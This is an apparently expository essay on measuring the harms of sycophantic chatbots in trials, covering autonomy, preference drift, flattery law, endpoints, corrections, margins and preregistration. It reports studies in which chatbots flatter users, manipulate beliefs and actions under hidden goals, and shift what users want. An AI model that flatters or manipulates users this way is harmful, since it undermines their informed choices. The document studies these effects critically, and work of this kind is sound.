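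Users seemed to have adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret sending a message may not come back to say so. A trial would need about 260,000 conversations per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a restriction that halved the second rate, and more if many conversations came from the same users.

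Users mostly rated such exchanges above average, except when they seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted someone else's. Anthropic also found that users mostly asked for the kind of response they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back. People who request a verdict have little reason to feel controlled by it, so a questionnaire about feeling controlled would probably miss many of these cases.

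HumanAgencyBench and the Claude study both measure the conversation rather than its effect on the user. The benchmark uses simulated users, so it has no real person whose choices could change. The Claude study has real users, but Sharma and colleagues could see only single transcripts, which rarely reveal a person's values. They compare the situation to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates the potential for harm but does no harm if the doctor acts as the patient would wish. For example, two people could ask for the same break-up message and receive the same reply. If one had decided months ago and the other was angry for an evening, only the second has lost anything. Even a better classifier could not tell them apart from identical transcripts, but asking them a follow-up question a week later might reveal the difference.

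Rating errors add to the problem. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but even one-level errors can distort the count of moderate cases when mild ones are much more common. About 1 conversation in 60 had mild potential for distorted beliefs, and 1 in 245 had moderate potential. If the classifier rated one mild conversation in ten a level too high, the moderate count would rise by about 40%. A difference in tone between two models could cause such errors in only one arm of an experiment.

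### Persuasion, manipulation and what people then do

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, as opposed to persuasion by evidence and argument. It reports nine Google DeepMind studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments measured both the conversations and the participants.

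Participants rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100. Two groups then talked to a Gemini model with a hidden goal. In one group the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards, which also favoured one side. Everyone then rated their belief again, and the researchers tested whether they would act on it by committing to something in principle and by committing money.

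Separating belief from action is useful because one can change without the other. One person may come to favour a policy but donate nothing to support it, while another may donate to end an awkward conversation without being persuaded. The second person has arguably lost more autonomy, but a belief scale would show no change.

The model could shift both beliefs and behaviour, and the results differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced participants, so a trial cannot use a count of such tactics in transcripts as a surrogate for their effect on users. A change in belief does not prove manipulation either. Some participants presumably responded to good arguments, so Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy". The comparison between the two chatbot groups comes closer to isolating manipulation,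 because both models had a hidden goal. The experiments varied instructions, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces such tactics.

Opinion change is also a poor measure of lost autonomy because it does not show whether users knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. Suppose that one chatbot tells users it will argue for an economic policy and moves their opinion by ten points on a 100-point scale, while another argues for the policy without disclosing that aim and moves opinion by two points. Judged by opinion change, the open chatbot would look five times as harmful. Yet only its users could weigh the arguments knowing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

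### When use changes what people want

Even with a perfect measure of what users endorse, researchers would still have to choose between users' judgements from before and after they used the AI. In the steering experiment by Kirk and colleagues, for instance, friendlier models increased people's wish for AI companionship. Someone who began the month wanting more human company might object to that change beforehand but welcome it afterwards.

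Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Let θₜ stand for a person's preferences at time t, and let R_θ(s, a) be how good it is, by preferences θ, for the AI to take action a in situation s. The action can change both the next situation and the next preferences, θₜ₊₁. Judged by one fixed set of preferences θ, an AI's policy π is worth

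U_θ(π) = E[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ)]

and the ranking of two policies can depend on which θ the judge uses. A developer who assumes that preferences never change may unintentionally reward a model for changing them.

Suppose a user values an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with a chatbot at 3. An unrestricted chatbot draws the user into spending a month of evenings with it. The user then values those evenings at 9 and evenings with friends at 4, and keeps spending evenings with the chatbot. With a restricted chatbot, the user's preferences stay the same and the user sees friends. The table applies five of the paper's standards to this case.

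| Preferences that count | Unrestricted | Restricted | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those held before the trial | 3 | 8 | Counts welcome new tastes against the model |
| Those held at the end, in each arm | 9 | 8 | Rewards a model for making people want what it offers |
| Those held at each moment | 3, then 9 | 8 | The result can depend on the length of the trial |
| Those the user would have had without AI | 3 | 8 | Nobody can observe them for an individual |
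| An ideal set, such as fully informed preferences | Unknown | Unknown | Somebody has to choose the ideal |

The fourth row assumes that the user's preferences would have stayed the same without AI. A third group without a chatbot could show the average drift in preferences, but not what any one person would have wanted. If users judge each moment as it happens, the unrestricted arm averages 6 after two months and overtakes the restricted arm after six months, although nothing new has happened to anyone in between. This comparison also assumes that a 9 from the changed user means the same as a 9 from the original one, which is doubtful.

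Under a more cautious standard, an AI's influence is acceptable only if it leaves the person at least as well off as inaction would, by every set of preferences they could hold. Researchers could adapt this for a two-arm trial by declaring a winner only when users' earlier and later preferences favour the same arm. In the example they disagree, so there would be no winner. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and conclude that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious.

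Researchers can at least show the disagreement by asking participants before the trial which changes in themselves they would welcome, such as relying less on friends for advice. At the end, participants can judge both how they changed and their earlier answers. If the judgements from before and after the trial favour different arms, the report should include both, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

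### What California's chatbot law leaves out

Researchers could use a legal definition as a ready-made standard, and California came close to adopting one in 2026. Two parallel bills on children's use of companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, contained the same definitions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), a reply was "sycophantic" if it validated what the user preferred or desired "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It was "excessively sycophantic" if it did so to a degree that would probably do substantial damage to the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". This test closely follows California's existing definition of a dark pattern, a manipulative interface design. SB 1119 still contained the definitions in July, along with a duty on companies to prevent excessively sycophantic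 replies to children, according to the committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

Neither definition became law. The governor signed the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin in July 2027. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. Autonomy now appears only in the definition of a dark pattern, and the ban on dark patterns covers the design of the safety features and controls the law requires, not the chatbot's replies.

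The enacted wording is easier to check, since an auditor can look for flattery in a transcript without establishing why the company trained the model that way or how the flattery affected the child's decisions. But it is narrower, and might not cover a chatbot that calmly confirmed a teenager's false suspicion about a friend without praising the teenager. A trial could count flattery to help assess compliance with this rule, but that count would not measure autonomy. The abandoned wording would not have supplied a measure either, because it did not define "autonomy".

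### Whether autonomy can decide a trial

Autonomy in general cannot yet serve as a primary endpoint. Researchers would have to choose among meanings that can favour different arms, and nobody appears to have shown that any of these measures can distinguish manipulation from sound persuasion among chatbot users. A validation experiment could test this by giving one group honest arguments, another manipulative arguments for the same conclusion, and a third neither. A good measure should give worse results for manipulation than for honest argument, even when both change the same number of minds. The design by Akbulut and colleagues would need little change because it already ends with a debriefing, after which researchers could ask participants whether they stand by their commitments.

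Until such a test succeeds, the most useful secondary endpoints are the share of people who keep their decision after seeing the other model's answer and the share whose action matches the intention they recorded. The second measure, faithful enactment, could be a primary endpoint for an assistant that sends messages or makes bookings, provided researchers register it under that name and not as autonomy.

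## Which endpoint decides: ranking, margins and corrections for several tests

A trial can measure satisfaction, wellbeing, belief accuracy, skill and some aspects of autonomy in the same people, but the results will seldom all favour the same arm. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues shows how much the conclusion can depend on the way researchers combine these results. It varied the chatbot's instructions and had four registered primary outcomes. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

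| Outcome | Rank | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI for advice, relative to friends and family | Primary | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Primary | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | Primary | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Self-enhancement (rating oneself above the average person) | Primary | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Satisfaction with social contacts | Exploratory | −0.20 | 0.022 |

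The study found an effect if one significant primary outcome is enough, but not if all four must be significant. If one is enough but the p-value must be corrected for testing four outcomes, the simplest correction multiplies 0.034 by four, giving 0.14, and no primary outcome is significant. Ibrahim and colleagues corrected for comparing several groups on each outcome, but not for testing four outcomes.

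The shift towards AI advice is moderate evidence. It was a registered primary outcome, but it was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Ordinary conversations might produce a smaller shift. It is also unclear whether the shift is harmful, since some people have friends who give bad advice. The three non-significant results do not rule out harm. For feeling understood by other people, for example, the p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.07. The drop in social satisfaction is best treated as a hypothesis, because the correction did not cover the study's other exploratory measures. Time spent with other people did not change detectably.

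In a separate study, 500 people had short chats with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Afterwards, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The researchers had registered this as their primary prediction, so the result is strong evidence of what people prefer after three turns of conversation. But it measures session satisfaction, and people who chose the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

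### False positives across several tests

When a restriction has no effect at all, a test at the 5% level still finds a significant difference one time in twenty. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

Measuring each outcome at two times makes ten tests and raises the chance to 40%. Outcomes from the same people are usually correlated, which lowers these figures but does not remove the problem.

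Holm's correction keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, however the outcomes are correlated. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and they stop at the first failure. Suppose a trial produces these five results:

| Endpoint | p | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
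|---|---|---|---|
| Belief accuracy | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| Unaided skill | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Keeping a decision after a second opinion | 0.03 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No, so testing stops |
| Satisfaction | 0.04 | Not tested | No |
| Wellbeing | 0.20 | Not tested | No |

Four of the five p-values are below 0.05, but only two results remain significant after correction. Under the simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.01, only belief accuracy would remain significant.

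*When to adjust alpha during multiple testing* (Rubin, 2021) argues that a correction is appropriate only when any one significant result would be enough to support a joint claim. If researchers draw a separate conclusion about each hypothesis, Rubin argues, each test keeps its ordinary error rate. On this view, Ibrahim and colleagues did not need to correct across their four outcomes if they made four separate claims. The logic is sound, but readers tend to remember the significant result and forget the other three. When a trial is meant to produce one verdict on a restriction, "it improved at least one outcome" is a joint claim, so the correction applies.

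A correction also doesn't resolve conflicts between significant results. If belief accuracy rose and unaided skill fell, and both changes remained significant after Holm's correction, the trial would still have no verdict.

### Five ways to reach one verdict

Researchers running drug trials face the same choice, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the main options in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its guidance for drug companies. The simplest is a single primary endpoint, which needs no correction and lets researchers plan the trial around one measure. But in a chatbot trial, a restriction could pass a test of belief accuracy while making people miserable.

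Researchers can instead require success on every one of several endpoints. In migraine trials, for example, a company may have to show that the drug relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. No correction is necessary, because a false positive on one endpoint isn't enough to pass. However, this requirement lowers power. If two independent endpoints each have 80% power, the chance of passing both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Raising each to about 90% restores the overall figure to 80% but takes about a third more participants. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024), which describes Spotify's rules for experiments, calculates that with ten independent endpoints at 80% power each, the chance of passing all of them is below 11%. The FDA does not allow companies to make up for the lost power by relaxing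 the significance level.

In other cases, success on any one endpoint is enough. A burn treatment, for example, would be worth having if it either sped up healing or reduced scarring. A correction such as Holm's is appropriate here. Requiring only one success suits a restriction poorly unless the trial also guards against losses, because a restriction with mixed effects becomes more likely to succeed on at least one endpoint as researchers add more.

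A fixed testing order avoids dividing the 5% among the endpoints. Researchers rank the endpoints in advance, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first that fails. If the order were belief accuracy, skill, decisions, satisfaction and wellbeing, the five p-values above would make the first four endpoints significant. If wellbeing came first, testing would stop there and no endpoint would be significant. The order should therefore follow importance, and researchers have to accept that formal testing ends if the first endpoint fails.

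The remaining option is to combine the endpoints into one weighted score, called a composite. This removes the need for several tests, but somebody has to choose the weights.

### How to show that a loss is small

A restriction might be worth having even if users enjoy the chatbot slightly less. A non-significant difference doesn't show that the loss is small, so researchers need a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they set a margin, Δ, equal to the largest loss they will accept. The restricted arm passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the treatment effect lies above −Δ. For example, the emotional-health result in the steering experiment by Kirk and colleagues (−0.05 to 0.05) would pass with a margin of 0.10 but not 0.03.

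If the true difference is zero, the usual sample-size formula applies with Δ in place of d, so halving the margin quadruples the required sample size. This may tempt researchers to choose a margin to fit the sample size they can recruit. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, calls this bad practice in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). If a feasible trial can't exclude a loss that matters, researchers should say so. The agency wants companies to justify a margin by what the loss would mean for patients, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. It also expects an acceptable loss to be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important.

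Researchers can translate the wellbeing margin into numbers of people. With the bell curve and cut-off used earlier, a drop of 0.10 standard deviations puts about 14,000 more people per million in serious trouble, compared with 6,700 for a drop of 0.05. A developer who prefers the wider margin would have to justify accepting the larger number.

Existing experiments can help set the margin for satisfaction. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people rated an approving chatbot about 0.3 standard deviations higher than a disapproving one. A margin of 0.3 would therefore allow satisfaction to fall by as much as it does when a disapproving chatbot replaces an approving one. Half of that, 0.15, is a reasonable starting point. Researchers could test it by showing users pairs of conversations whose average ratings differ by that amount and asking whether they would mind getting the lower-rated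 one.

Developers may argue for a wider satisfaction margin because they expect the restriction to leave people better informed. The European Medicines Agency rejects this kind of argument at the planning stage, when the advantage is only an assumption. Also requiring a proven gain in accuracy partly meets the objection, but a barely detectable gain would then be enough to allow the largest permitted loss of satisfaction. Researchers who want to allow a bigger loss in return for a bigger gain should specify how much gain each margin requires, for example a margin of 0.20 if accuracy rises by at least 0.15.

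A non-inferiority test is easier to pass when the trial is run carelessly. Suppose a restriction lowers wellbeing by 0.08 standard deviations among people who use the chatbot, but only a quarter of participants open it. The average drop across all participants is then 0.02, and a large trial could easily find the restriction non-inferior at a margin of 0.05. Low use would make an ordinary test for improvement harder to pass. One safeguard is to include a comparison between conditions that should differ on the endpoint, such as the conversation topics in the steering experiment. If the trial can't detect that expected difference, its finding of "no loss" deserves little trust.

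### A complete rule and three possible results

These parts can be combined into one rule, with all effects in standard deviations and positive numbers favouring the restricted arm. The restriction helps if

1. the interval for belief accuracy lies entirely above 0,
2. the interval for satisfaction lies entirely above −0.15, and
3. the interval for wellbeing lies entirely above −0.05.

The rule fails if any interval lies entirely below its line. Every other result is inconclusive. "Wellbeing is not worse" has to mean the third condition, because no trial can rule out very small losses.

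The table applies the rule to three invented trials. The intervals are about as wide as a trial with 2,450 finishers per arm would produce, if baseline scores for accuracy and wellbeing correlate at 0.7 with the final scores.

| Trial | Belief accuracy | Satisfaction | Wellbeing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | Restriction helps |
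| B | +0.12 (0.08 to 0.16) | −0.25 (−0.31 to −0.19) | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | Rule fails |
| C | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.01) | Inconclusive |

In trial A, users like the restricted model less, and the loss is statistically significant but smaller than the margin. This restriction would fail Spotify's rule. Schultzberg and colleagues require at least one improvement and no unacceptable loss on the protected measures, but they also block any change that makes a measure significantly worse, however slightly. That condition is sensible for a music app, where a decline usually means something is wrong. But a restriction on flattery will probably reduce satisfaction somewhat, and a large enough trial will make even a trivial drop significant, so the condition would block nearly every such restriction.

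Trial B has the largest gain in accuracy but still fails, because its loss of satisfaction is clearly beyond the margin. The unrestricted model does not win either. Its users are less well informed by 0.12 standard deviations, so it would fail a similar rule written in its favour with a margin of 0.05 for accuracy. The sensible response is to look for a milder restriction.

Trial C's result for wellbeing is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with a drop of 0.07, more than the margin allows, and also with a small gain. An analyst who looked only at significance would mistake this for no effect and declare success. Researchers need to decide before the trial what happens after such a result, and the burden of proof can matter as much as any of the margins. An inconclusive result leaves the unrestricted model in use if the developer has to prove that a restriction is safe before adopting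 it, but leaves the restriction in place if the developer has to prove that training on users' approval is safe.

Inconclusive results will be common unless the trial is large. Suppose a restriction's true effects are +0.08, −0.08 and 0. With 2,450 finishers per arm, it would meet the accuracy condition about 97% of the time and each of the other two about 69% of the time. If the three results are independent, it would meet all three conditions in 46% of trials. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted chance of missing a true success by the number of conditions. Dividing a 20% chance by three leaves about 7% per condition, or 93% power for each, which requires about 4,900 finishers per arm. The significance levels need no correction, because all three conditions must hold.

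### Composite scores and their hidden weights

A composite would always produce a number for trial A, but its sign depends on the weights. With 40% on accuracy, 20% on satisfaction and 40% on wellbeing, the score is

0.4 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.01 = +0.020

With 30%, 50% and 20%, it is −0.014. The data are the same, and the winner changes.

Researchers may weight endpoints without noticing. If they add up raw scores from a 100-point satisfaction slider and a ten-question quiz, satisfaction will dominate the total because its numbers are bigger. Dividing each score by its standard deviation fixes this, but treats one standard deviation of satisfaction as equal in value to one of wellbeing. Since a chatbot's manner changes satisfaction far more than wellbeing, satisfaction will often determine the combined result even when the weights are equal.

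Heart trials have a similar problem. They often count the first of several events, such as death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen an artery. *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint* pooled 63 cardiovascular trials and found that the procedure, the least important of these outcomes, was the most frequent and the one treatment changed most. A reader who sees a "reduction in major cardiac events" might assume that the treatment prevented deaths.

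A composite can also hide harm. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* gives the example of a sedating drug that scores well on the composite because it relieves pain and improves sleep, even though it impairs people's ability to function. The FDA therefore considers it essential to examine each component separately, even when the composite succeeds. A soothing chatbot could similarly raise satisfaction and mood while leaving people with false beliefs.

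Defenders of a composite can point out that someone has to decide about the restriction anyway, and that written weights are easier to criticise than a committee's impressions. The margins in the three-part rule are weights too. Under that rule, a loss of satisfaction counts for nothing until it reaches 0.15 and then outweighs any gain in accuracy, which is an odd way to value anything. With a composite, by contrast, a small change in the result changes the value only slightly.

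People can only criticise weights if they know what the weights imply. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, led to a dispute about this. According to a critic in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a defender of the index had called its trade-offs irrelevant and said it was incorrect even to calculate them. The critic replied that the trade-off between two components is the ratio of their weights, so anyone who uses the index has accepted it. Wydick (2026) finds that economists often build indices by following convention, without a clear idea of what they want to measure. Users of a composite made that way see a winner without learning that somebody decided how much enjoyment a correct belief is worth.

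Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, offer a partial solution. People who can't agree on one set of weights may still agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each component, and researchers can then check whether the verdict holds throughout that range. More than two-thirds of countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 were not robust. In trial A, the gain in accuracy equals the loss of satisfaction, so the restricted arm wins for everyone who gives accuracy at least as much weight as satisfaction. If the agreed range includes weights that strongly favour satisfaction, the researchers should report that the verdict depends on values and say where it changes.

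### Who should set the weights and margins

Developers know their products best and have the data to predict the effects of a margin. They also earn money from models that people enjoy and keep using, so a developer that sets its own margins has a reason to make the one for satisfaction strict and the one for wellbeing loose. Spotify's system suggests a way to limit this. Schultzberg and colleagues note that a company can let each team choose the metrics it hopes to improve while requiring every team to track certain protective metrics. For chatbots, a body outside the company would have to choose the required metrics.

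Users have the strongest claim to decide how much enjoyment to give up for better information, because they experience both the loss and the gain. Researchers can ask them to choose between described outcomes, such as a friendlier chatbot and one that is right slightly more often. They should ask before the trial, since using either model for a month may change users' answers. Averaging the answers can mislead. If half the users care almost only about comfort and the other half almost only about accuracy, a compromise will suit hardly anyone, and it may be better to offer both models.

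Users' answers are a weaker guide to rare or delayed harm. Someone who is doing well can't easily judge how much risk a vulnerable person should bear, and a few vulnerable users will have little effect on an average. An outside panel that includes clinicians and people who have been harmed by chatbots could set the wellbeing margin instead. Panel members bring their own ideas of a good life, so they should publish their reasons and state how many people could be harmed within their margin.

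A regulator could make such a margin binding and apply it equally to competing companies, so that no developer gains by accepting more harm. But regulators move slowly, and a number fixed in law could outlast the evidence behind it. Regulators are better placed to require a justified wellbeing margin, set independently of the developer, than to write weights for every outcome into law. Users can decide how to trade satisfaction against accuracy, and the developer can choose any restriction that passes.

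## Registering the endpoints before the results are seen

A rule with fixed margins constrains researchers only if they write it before they know how each arm did. Suppose a trial measures five kinds of outcome with three instruments each, once after a month and again after three months. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 comparisons. If the restriction has no effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference is

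1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

An analyst who hopes a particular arm will win has a 53% chance of finding a significant result in its favour. Both figures would be lower in practice because answers from the same people are correlated. Picking the best result also exaggerates its size. With 2,450 people per arm, the most favourable of the 30 comparisons would on average show an advantage of about 0.06 standard deviations, even though the true difference is zero.

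Holm's correction deals with the false positives, and a larger trial reduces the exaggeration. Neither helps when the endpoints truly disagree, as rated quality and willingness to repair a quarrel did in the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues. Ten times as many participants would only have made both results more certain, and anyone who then chose between the endpoints would have been deciding which AI came out ahead. Researchers who register the endpoint have to choose it before they can base the choice on the results.

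### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements from before and after registration became normal. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later teams had registered their trial before publishing it, but none of the earlier teams had.

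Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success.

However, the registered trials were also the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused it. They found no sign that the later treatments were tested against stronger alternatives, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But they acknowledge that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and that the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

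Kaplan and Irvin's tables show another possible cause. The primary outcome was a measurement, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, in 16 of the earlier trials but only four of the later ones. The rest counted events such as strokes or deaths. Treatments can often improve such measurements without preventing any deaths. This cannot be the whole explanation, because successes also fell among the trials that counted events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. It is also uncertain whether the later trials were registered before data collection, because Kaplan and Irvin checked only that registration came before publication, and 18 of the 25 had started before 2000.

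A success rate of 8% is also low for large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large medical trials, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of them (28%). The heart trials therefore suggest that researchers once found successes by choosing among outcomes, but they cannot show how often this happened.

### Switching outcomes after registering them

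Outcome switching means registering one primary endpoint and reporting another. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for this and similar discrepancies in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. They compared each trial's published outcomes with those planned before the trial began, as recorded in a protocol or registry entry.

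The trials' researchers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes they had specified and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. On average, each paper added 5.4 outcomes without telling readers that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the papers broke.

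These figures cover undeclared departures, some of which may have been harmless. Goldacre and colleagues treated any openly declared change as correct reporting, and did not judge whether a discrepancy affected a trial's conclusion. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and the switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

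Registration makes endpoint switching detectable but does not prevent it. To detect it, someone has to compare the paper with the registry record, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

### What the record has to fix

The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* gives medical researchers a checklist for planning a trial, and Hopewell, Chan and colleagues' *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) gives one for reporting it. Both define an outcome by the variable measured, the form used in the analysis (such as a final score or a change), the method of combining individual results, and the date of measurement. A trial of a restriction also needs a direction, margins and a definition of failure. The table shows a possible entry for wellbeing.

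| What the record fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Construct | Emotional wellbeing during the last two weeks of a four-week trial |
| Exact items | The five WHO-5 statements in their published wording, scored from 0 to 100 |
| Date | Day 28, accepting answers from day 27 to day 31 |
| Summary measure | Difference in mean final scores, adjusted for baseline scores and divided by the baseline standard deviation |
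| Direction | Restricted minus unrestricted, so positive numbers favour the restricted arm |
| Margin | A loss of 0.05 standard deviations |
| Population | Everyone assigned to an arm, including people who stopped using the chatbot |
| Exclusions | People who fail an attention check before assignment, and nobody afterwards |
| Missing data | Estimated from earlier answers, then again with the restricted arm's missing scores set 0.1 standard deviations lower |
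| Failure | The whole 95% interval lies below −0.05; an interval that crosses −0.05 is inconclusive |

An entry that said only "wellbeing after a month" would be too vague, because it would allow 16 different analyses. Researchers could use any of the four questionnaires in the steering experiment by Kirk and colleagues, analyse either final scores or changes in score, and include either all participants or only those who finished.

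Exclusions after assignment can be just as damaging. In the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, the exclusion rule removed far more of the control group than of the AI group. Missing answers can also change whether a trial passes. In the invented trial A, the wellbeing interval ran from −0.03 to 0.05, which passes. If a fifth of each arm had not answered, and the missing people in the restricted arm were 0.1 standard deviations worse off than the analysis assumed, the interval would move down by 0.02. Its lower end would then reach the margin of −0.05, and the trial would no longer pass.

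The SPIRIT checklist also covers who may see interim results and who decides whether to stop early. This matters for a chatbot trial because answers arrive continuously. A team that tests the data five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference has a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

### Freezing the two models

A drug is normally in its final form before a large trial begins, but training a chatbot produces many checkpoints, and the choice of checkpoint can decide the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the late checkpoints of a training run differ in their effect on users' belief accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A developer tests ten restricted checkpoints on users, keeps the best one, and picks an unrestricted checkpoint at random. If the tests are accurate, the restricted arm starts with an average advantage of 0.077 standard deviations,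 almost the whole gain in accuracy that trial A reported. Another trial of the same two models would show this advantage again, but the restriction would not have caused it.

Researchers can prevent this by setting a rule before training and applying it to both arms, such as using the checkpoint saved after a fixed number of steps. They should also record how many training runs they will do, since the same recipe can produce somewhat different models each time. If separate runs vary by 0.05 standard deviations, the difference between one restricted and one unrestricted run varies by 0.07 by chance, however many people take part. With five runs per arm and users spread evenly among them, the chance variation in the difference between arms falls to 0.03.

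The steps then follow in this order.

1. The researchers register the endpoints, the analysis and the rule for choosing checkpoints.
2. The developer trains the models and applies the rule.
3. The developer freezes the chosen models, together with their hidden instructions, memory, safety filters and settings for generating text.
4. The researchers add a digital fingerprint of each frozen model to the record. This is a short code computed from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them.
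5. Recruitment begins.

Throughout these steps, the endpoint has to stay out of both training and model selection. A developer who uses the trial's quiz questions to choose a checkpoint is optimising for the quiz, even if no question ever appears in the training data. The same applies to using a close proxy for the endpoint, such as a reward model that predicts quiz scores. An outside group can write the questions and keep them from the developer until the models are frozen. Publishing the questions in the registration would reveal them to the developer, so the group can publish a cryptographic hash of them instead and release the questions after the trial. Readers can then check that nobody changed them.

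Existing experiments have done parts of this. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 steering vectors and saved each at several stages. They chose one using automated scores for how much it changed the model's friendliness and how coherent the text remained. They then tested it on 297 people in a separately registered calibration study, which led them to use strengths from −1 to +1 in the main trial. Participants in the calibration study rated how much they liked the replies, which gave a preview of one outcome, but the study did not measure wellbeing after a month. Ibrahim and colleagues used a single dated version of GPT-4o with the same generation settings in every condition. Otherwise, an update could have changed the chatbots during the three-week study.

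### Reporting what changed

Even careful researchers depart from their plans, because questionnaires turn out to overlap and statistical models fail to run. Under the CONSORT guidelines, authors report important changes made after the trial starts, including unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give the reasons. Disclosure is most useful when it also includes the result of the original plan.

Ibrahim and colleagues list three departures from the preregistered plan for their three-week study. One concerns their plan to adjust every primary analysis for participants' answers at the start. They didn't do this for the inclination to ask AI for advice, because the first survey had asked about chatbots in general and the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot. The reason is sensible, and they report that the conclusion is the same with the adjustment.

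The second departure is harder to assess. They planned to let each participant have a separate trend over time in the weekly analyses, and to use a simpler model only if that one failed to run. They used the simpler model throughout, but the published note does not mention a failure or give results from the planned model. Ignoring differences in people's trends can make an estimate look more certain than it is. The inclination to ask AI was the only significant primary outcome, and only narrowly so, so a modest increase in uncertainty could make it non-significant.

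The third concerns effect sizes, for which the plan had no formula. For weekly outcomes, Ibrahim and colleagues divided the difference between groups by the standard deviation of participants' averages over the study. Averages vary less than single answers, so this formula tends to give larger effect sizes. The 0.19 for asking AI is therefore not strictly comparable with the figures for the other three primary outcomes, which they measured only before and after the study.

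Kirk and colleagues made larger changes to their measures. They combined seven weekly questions about attachment into four scores, keeping separation distress as the single question they had registered. They also combined four health questionnaires into two scores. They explain both decisions by the correlations between answers, but leave both out of their note on deviations, so readers have to check the registration to find out whether they were planned. For the health scores, though, they set each question's weight using only answers from before the trial, so the weights could not depend on which arm did better.

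They do disclose in their note that they rearranged the groups of tests that share a correction for multiple testing, which can affect what counts as significant. They re-ran the analysis with the registered groups and found the same pattern. They also say that they collected further registered outcomes, including whether the chatbot could influence donations to charity, and will report them in another paper. Disclosing this is much better than silently omitting those outcomes, but readers cannot see how the friendlier models did on every registered outcome until the second paper appears.

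### Bad endpoints, lost discoveries and vague plans

A developer could register thumbs-up ratings as the only endpoint, follow the plan exactly and report lower ratings as evidence that a restriction harms users. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* warns that the protocol of a badly designed trial can satisfy every item on the checklist. Registration also protects less here than in many drug trials, because a developer can guess without data that a model trained on thumbs-up ratings will receive more of them.

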